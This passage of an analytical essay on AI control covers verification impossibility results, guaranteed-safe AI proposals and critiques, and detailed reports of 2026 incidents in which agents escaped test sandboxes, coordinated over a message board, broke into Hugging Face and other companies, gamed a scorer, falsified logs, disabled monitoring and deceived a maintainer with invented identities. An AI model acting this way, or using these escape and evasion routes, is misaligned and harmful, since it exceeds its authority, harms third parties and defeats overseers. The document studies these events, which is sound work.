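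Making a rulebook longer still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a program that opens the safe if the rulebook certifies it and otherwise does nothing. Certifying this program would be a mistake, because it would then open the safe. The rulebook therefore doesn't certify it, and the program does nothing, so it is safe but uncertified. This program is only slightly longer than the rulebook. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a similar result by measuring a system's complexity as the length of its shortest description. For any fixed and reliable verifier, there is a level of complexity beyond which it can't certify systems that do comply.

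Real computers have limited memory, so in principle every question about them is decidable. A computer with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. But even 1,000 bits, far less than a cheap calculator has, allow about 10<sup>301</sup> states, which is too many to check. A time limit is more useful, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no method that is always right can be much faster than running the program this way.

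He also measured how often the problem arises by generating 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. Cases that a reasonable test would miss are therefore rare among random programs, but AI agents don't write random programs, so these rates are of little use for judging them.

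The theorems matter most when somebody writes a program to defeat the gatekeeper. An AI system with no reason to evade its overseers is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but a capable system trying to evade them could write one on purpose. How worrying these results are in practice therefore depends heavily on the argument's second premise, that capable systems gain reasons to resist correction.

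### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the best-known case that people cannot control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he objects that researchers assume the control problem is solvable, although nobody has shown that it is, even in principle. He concludes that researchers can hope for "safer AI" but never for completely safe AI.

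He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

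In each successive case, the car relies more on its own judgement and less on the passenger's orders. Yampolskiy argues that people can have full safety or full control but not both, and that the cases in between guarantee neither. The trade-off is real but can be very small. If the car takes ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder, the passenger has given up hardly any control and avoided a crash.

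His argument against explicit control is a paradox. Suppose someone orders an AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. This proves that no machine can follow every order anyone could give it. No employee can either, and their managers don't lose any useful control as a result. The most important order is "stop", which involves no paradox.

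Yampolskiy also gathers impossibility results from other fields and argues that solving the control problem would contradict several of them. In control theory, for example, some systems have states that no signal can steer them into, or internal states that nobody can work out from the outputs. But engineers can test a design for these faults, and often fix them by adding a motor or a sensor. Another result, by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, is that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy objects that people can't model a superintelligence. But they might not need to model all of it, just as someone can fence a dog into a garden without understanding the dog's mind.

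Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a similar result, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Their definitions are also strict. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that did worse than people on a few contrived questions would not count as an AGI, but it could still be extremely powerful and perfectly safe.

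Yampolskiy accepts that simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, can be fully verified. He deliberately concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and for that case it is hard to answer his complaint that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. He quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a mathematical proof that something is impossible from "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for proof, but most of his arguments about realistic systems are closer to the second. Not seeing a way to control such a system is still a good reason not to build it until somebody finds one.

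### Systems designed for checking

The undecidability theorems concern arbitrary programs, meaning all possible ones, but a developer has to vouch only for the program it built. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this their main reply to the theorems. They want developers to build systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training a model first and trying to verify it afterwards.

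An ordinary neural network is already guaranteed to stop, because it does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each input. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and someone could in principle check the output for each. In practice there are far too many to check, since even a dozen characters of text allow about 10<sup>29</sup> inputs.

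Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A separate program, the judge, examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. It is then easy to prove that no rejected output gets out, whatever the network does. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that approves the right outputs.

Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps or a penalty that grows with time until continuing is never worthwhile. The counter looks much safer because it can work regardless of the model's goals, whereas the penalty works only if it influences the model's behavior. But an agent can still do a lot of harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed stopping makes questions about alignment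 decidable, which doesn't mean that the answers will be good or can be computed in a reasonable time.

Checking an agent's outputs one at a time can also fail to make it safe and useful over a whole task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. In one study, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. According to the review, most of its main findings, including this type of result, rest on only one or two studies in narrow areas.

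Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that someone can in principle check any one finite system, but adds that this can take impossibly long. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but nobody could ever search them all. He points out that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and proves that none can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate.

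That conclusion is too strong. His theorem covers only forms of self-modification that can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, and designers can try to rule those out. If all of a system's outputs pass through a filter it can't alter, the system can rewrite the rest of itself and still send out only approved outputs. Keeping the filter out of the system's reach is a containment problem and may be very difficult, but the theorem doesn't prove it impossible.

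Programmers already work around undecidability. Pérez-Acle's examples include the verifier for eBPF, a technology that lets users run small programs inside the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones, which programmers can then rewrite in a form it can handle. But nobody has found a way to build a leading AI model in a form that can be verified like this, because its behaviour comes from billions of trained weights.

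A safeguard that sometimes fails can also be good enough. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can perfectly detect every computer virus, but antivirus software is still useful. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession about phone apps. Nobody can prove that opening one won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, but people are right to open them anyway. They say it is "not obvious" whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. The theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but they don't set a minimum error rate for a good checker on the programs it would be used on in practice.

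### The programme for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, 2024) sets out the most ambitious programme for proving AI systems safe. It argues that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful systems, and that developers should have to produce a quantitative guarantee. Such a guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

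Suppose a neural network operates the pump that fills a water tank. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 1,000 litres. The designers put a simple rule between the network and the pump: once a second, the software reads a gauge, and it lets the pump run for the next second only if the reading is 970 litres or less. Their world model makes these assumptions:

- The pump adds at most 20 litres a second, and stops at once when the software switches it off.
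- The gauge is never wrong by more than 5 litres.
- Water enters the tank only through the pump.

If the reading is 970 or less, the tank holds at most 975 litres, and another second of pumping brings it to at most 995. If the reading is higher, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. So if the tank is within its limit at the start of any second, it is still within its limit at the end. As long as it starts with no more than 1,000 litres, it will never exceed that.

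The proof covers every second the tank will ever operate, which testing could not do. It does not depend on the neural network, which could have any number of weights and could even have been trained to flood the building. Undecidability is not an obstacle here because the designers chose a rule that makes the proof easy.

But suppose the pump really takes two seconds to stop. The level could then climb from 995 litres to 1,035, and the tank would overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. Rain falling through an open hatch could have the same effect. The specification is also incomplete, since a system that never switched on the pump would satisfy it, and so would one that let the water become poisonous.

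Dalrymple and colleagues explain how doubts about the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *ε* is one in a million for each second of the tank's operation, the guaranteed probability is about 92% over a day but almost zero over a year. The tank might still be fine for a century, but the proof would give little reason to expect that.

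They don't expect to model everything precisely. People are especially hard to predict, so a proof can allow for a range of possible behaviour and show that the system is safe in every case. But if that range includes almost anything people might do, a verifier will be able to approve very few actions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn their own world models in a form that software can formally analyse, and keep correcting them as they gain experience. That could make detailed models much easier to produce, but somebody would still have to establish that they were accurate.

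### The critics' case

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because developers now have to convince people that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

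In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their best answer is that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where other people can challenge them. In the tank example, an inspector can read the list of assumptions and ask about the hatch.

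They also argue that if an AI can make reliable plans to take over, the world must be predictable enough for people to model too. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, whereas the world model behind a safety proof has to cover every route.

Even with a perfect world model, somebody would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, and whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it. An easier measure, such as hospital admissions, would bring back Russell's King Midas problem, because a system could reduce admissions by closing hospitals. The paper suggests Russell's assistance game as one remedy.

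Narrower specifications are much more promising. The paper's suggestions include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Even narrow specifications can be harder to define than they look. For example, Russell has proposed that developers prove a system won't copy itself, but it isn't obvious whether a system that writes the training data for its successor has copied itself.

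Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that designers should build systems whose safety they can formally verify. Melo and colleagues give the same answer to the halting problem. Omohundro agreed that replacing current technology with provably safe systems would be very challenging, and said it might involve "great hardship and loss of life". So the critics and the programme's supporters disagree less about how hard this is than about whether it is the best use of people's effort.

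### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would eventually do most of it. That hope now looks well founded. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

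People don't have to trust the AI that finds such a proof, or even understand the proof. A basic proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and experts can inspect that by hand. This also answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be another general AI, which would need its own supervisor. If the system being audited has to supply a proof, a very simple program can check it. To deceive people, the system would still have to find a flaw in the checker or get them to accept a misleading statement of what it had proved.

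Proofs that are easy to produce are most likely to help with containment. "No data leaves this machine except through this channel" is far easier to state precisely than "this model never harms anyone", and AI could help write sandbox software and a proof that the software meets that specification. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

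It is much less clear that AI could prove anything comparable about a large neural network. The statement to be proved might be false, and so have no proof, or it might be true for such complicated reasons that its proof is too long for any computer to handle. Developers could instead have AI replace some networks with ordinary software and prove that software correct. That seems feasible for a pump controller, but nobody has shown how to do it for everything a leading model can do.

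Proofs also don't supply specifications. When OpenAI's system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, mathematicians had agreed for more than twenty years on exactly what the conjecture was, but there is no similar agreement on what it means for an AI system to be safe. Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. Newer models may well do better, and AI can also help by criticising draft specifications or finding cases where two of them conflict.

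A mistake in the specification is easy to miss because the proof can succeed anyway. For the water tank, somebody might write that the gauge reading must never exceed 1,000 litres when they meant the amount of water. An AI could prove that a system meets this specification, and Lean could confirm every step, but if the gauge stuck at 900, the pump would keep running until the room flooded.

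## The 2026 incidents: loss of control or careless engineering

In 2026, OpenAI had tested its sandboxes and believed they were secure, but it had no proof. Its agents got out and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that their agents had also broken into strangers' computers. Some people see these incidents as Russell and Hinton's warning coming true, while several prominent researchers attribute them mainly to careless engineering.

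In April, Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox and messaged a researcher, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The testers had told it to try, but nobody asked for the break-ins that followed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The trouble began in training, two months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By May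 26 some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. OpenAI described these events in a technical report on August 26.

The company missed or misread several warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. By July 4 the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found that agents had given themselves administrator rights over it. The investigators fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or understand why agents talking to one another mattered. Tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight agents were on the internet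 again by another route, and within a day they had a new board.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve secret data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards that its public models have, to measure the tested models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

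On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and shared them on the board. Over the next three days the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

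The harm was modest for such deep access. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with catching the intrusion and counts more than 17,000 recorded actions.

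Hugging Face published that disclosure on July 16 and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its own part in the attack only on July 20, nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had first seen agents on the message board. By then the agents had returned to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster, which set off an alert. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

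OpenAI deserves little credit for ending the attack on Hugging Face. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once early on July 12, and nobody has explained why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI began halting the tests on July 19 and had shut down the research model and its close relatives by July 23, except for one version that it found later. OpenAI describes no resistance from the agents, but on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model found material left over from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access.

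### What METR found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

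The agents had a petty goal, which was to score well on ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags in the first few hours and received full marks.

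The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Only three to six agents in the whole dataset considered alerting a human, and none did.

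A few agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Some drew odd distinctions. While using a hacked computer, one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person.

METR's account has limits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. The model made mistakes in the analysis and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it lied. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where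 noted.

METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour, so the only account comes from OpenAI. The company found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training because they earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then continued, "We just need solve. Fine."

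### Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three break-ins already mentioned. The earliest dated from April. All three happened in tests run with an outside partner, Irregular, where a misunderstanding between the companies had left a supposedly offline simulation connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real:

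- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
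- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

The library's automatic security removed Mythos 5's software after about an hour. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, where the harness is the software around the model. That description is fair for the research model but too generous to Opus 4.7, which had worked out the truth. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed.

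Meta's disclosure of a similar break-in followed on August 5, as Egan reported.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident between July 25 and 28, days after OpenAI disclosed its own. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no resulting harm.

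AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. Some also had instructions that wrongly implied the task had no legitimate solution. But others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly, so tasks that seemed impossible can't be the whole explanation.

### The autumn cases and OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models in August while it strengthened the security of its research systems. Axios reported on August 18, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the pause was for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. Then a research model gained limited internet access despite the new precautions, and on September 20 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to *Managing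 frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, so the number is weak evidence of whether the new safeguards worked. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear of it until September.

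On October 20, OpenAI described two later cases that were more worrying for control. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even if the cause was harmless, a system that weakens its own monitoring may keep people from noticing in time that they need to stop it.

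Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers tests and some everyday work. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

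Incidents continued after companies added safeguards, although the known ones after July were smaller. By then companies were also looking much harder for incidents, and they choose which ones to publish. METR has called for companies to log every such incident and let outsiders investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without these measures, outsiders cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more or less frequent.

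### Whether better sandboxes would have been enough

LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

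The evidence on prevention mostly supports him. Anthropic or Irregular only had to check that the test machines were really offline. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

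That estimate probably overstates how effective the monitors are, because OpenAI had improved them using what it had learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if people respond to it properly. On June 27 OpenAI's staff received an alert, found out what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

Keeping up with known security fixes wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI either, because its agents got out through flaws that nobody had previously discovered. Disconnecting the tests completely, as the 420 scientists recommended in October, should have worked. But agents would then have had no online source of software, and the tests would have been less realistic. So the incidents were preventable, but calling them "totally preventable" understates the drawbacks of preventing them.

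Jordan also blames bad engineering. He told Cerf that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, and called OpenAI's experiments "rather stupid". Chemical engineers do set off small explosions to measure them, but behind thick walls, and testing an AI's hacking ability is similar. OpenAI's containment was too weak, so his criticism is largely right. But AI models, unlike explosives, can search for gaps in their containment and share them with other models, so even the standards of good chemical engineering might be too low for containing them.

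LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people asked is wrong about the most serious case. The instructions for ExploitGym allowed only one way of getting the flag, and the agents spent days trying to get round that rule. His claim fits Anthropic's tests better, since the instructions there set no limits on where to look, but nobody asked Opus 4.7 to attack a company that it had identified as real. Careless engineering explains how the model was able to reach the company, but not why it attacked.

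It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI's agents did what training had rewarded, which is close to Russell's complaint about objectives. LeCun's claim that a better sandbox would have stopped these agents is about containment. Someone can accept it and still agree with Russell about control, that nobody knows how to make the agents reliably stay within their instructions.

OpenAI has some evidence that ordinary safeguards also change what agents try to do. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. By a crude calculation, though, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

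### Whether the agents went rogue

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think "rogue AI" is a contradiction. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they argue that a truly general intelligence would question a plan that events had shown to be absurd. Language models can't do this, they say, because they are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has started. They therefore see the hacking of Hugging Face as evidence of the limits of AI's generality, not of a machine with a will of its own.

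Much of what happened fits this description. Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away signs that it was on the real internet. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. One of them noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" activity instead of its original task.

But some agents did question the plan. A few left the message board when its purpose became clear, and Anthropic's research model broke off its attack without prompting. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these models were only continuing a different story in which the hero has scruples. But then their theory would fit almost anything a model might do, and would do little to help predict whether the next one will stop.

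The contradiction also depends on what "general" means. A system could be very good at breaking into computers and poor at considering whether it should, and this combination worries people most. Hugging Face had to recover from the same attack whether or not its attackers could reflect on their actions. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems are risky, so they disagree with Russell and Hinton more about what the machines are than about whether people should worry.

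### What the agents hid, and from whom

Whether the agents concealed their actions matters for both readings. Careless engineering is easier to fix if the system leaves an accurate record. METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and that about 7% falsified small parts of it. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. They made almost no effort to disguise their reasoning, which described the cheating.

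OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither OpenAI nor METR explains the difference.

In other cases, agents did try to deceive people. Agents submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 lied to a maintainer using identities it had invented, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent. The simplest explanation is that agents deceived whatever they had to get past to finish the task. For most of OpenAI's agents this was scoring software, but a system whose success depends on a person's approval would have the same reason to deceive that person.

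### What the incidents show about more capable systems

Hinton told CNN that he found the incidents "somewhat scary" and that he expects "lots of nasty cyberattacks". Gardels, not Russell himself, connected Russell's views to Hugging Face, writing that a theoretical worry had now become real.

The agents' behaviour fits the argument's predictions about resource-seeking much better than those about self-preservation. METR had AI classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 66 showed a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure. Bostrom's account of instrumental subgoals would predict this, because both are useful for nearly any goal. However, some agents persuaded others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks while producing information for the group. One recruit, which still had a very large budget,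 hesitated and then agreed, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." These agents gave up their own work for others, unlike the agents in the laboratory shutdown experiments, which kept going to finish theirs.

People were also able to act against them. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, and a volunteer saw through Mythos 5's code. Once OpenAI and AISI knew what was happening, they could stop it. By the loose definition in the 2025 Senate bill, these were all loss-of-control incidents. None comes close to meeting the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". But by Carlucci and colleagues' test, which asks whether people can intervene soon enough to prevent serious harm, OpenAI had lost control of its agents for at least nine days, and it was lucky that their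 goal was so trivial.

The incidents are therefore strong evidence about how companies worked in 2026. Some of the world's best-funded developers ran agents that were good at hacking, with fewer safeguards than their customers had, and took days or months to notice the results. Better practice can fix much of this, and some practices have already changed.

The incidents are weaker evidence about much more capable systems. The attackers at Hugging Face were clumsy: they set off false alarms, apologised to one another, ignored each other's requests to wait, and misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat. A more capable model would make fewer of these mistakes. It might also have the judgement to stop, as Anthropic's newest model did, although that was a single run and the model stopped only after breaking in. Greater ability could therefore lead to more competent attacks or to more restraint,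 and three Anthropic models in three different situations are too few to show which is more likely.

More capable systems will also be harder to catch. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of what the models can't yet do. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own near miss. It said that in several of its cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

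## The case that control is a tractable problem

Many researchers accept that AI companies were careless in 2026 but don't think control is an unusually hard problem. Some expect ordinary safeguards to be enough if companies use them. Others would train AI systems to behave well, or build a different kind of system. These arguments are largely independent, so one could succeed even if the others fail.

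### Control as ordinary engineering

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this requires no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

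Narayanan and Kapoor see a wide range of familiar safeguards between perfect alignment and having a person approve every action. An operator can give a program only the permissions its task needs, keep logs for auditors, and install circuit breakers that halt everything when some measure passes a limit. Markets added such breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. These safeguards are attractive largely because none of them depends on the system's goals. A bank can likewise require two signatures on a large payment without knowing whether either clerk is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work of controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

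Their confidence also depends on having time, because developers have to turn a new AI method into a product and organisations then have to reorganise around it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, where one of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A system with bad judgement should therefore fail at minor work before anybody trusts it with major work.

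They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at the skills that matter most for control, such as forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Hinton's guard could be trusted with the kill switch. In the best-documented attempt to persuade a real person in the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. This fits their prediction, but it is only one case, and the maintainer had reason to be suspicious.

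Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a long reply. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that control without alignment is enough. Its main objection is that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will stop mattering.

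On adoption, they say Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Just before they wrote, an untested update had led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", and after a short break millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. In their view, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and use their newest models at once. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because it came mainly from an unreleased model, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories gave no protection against it.

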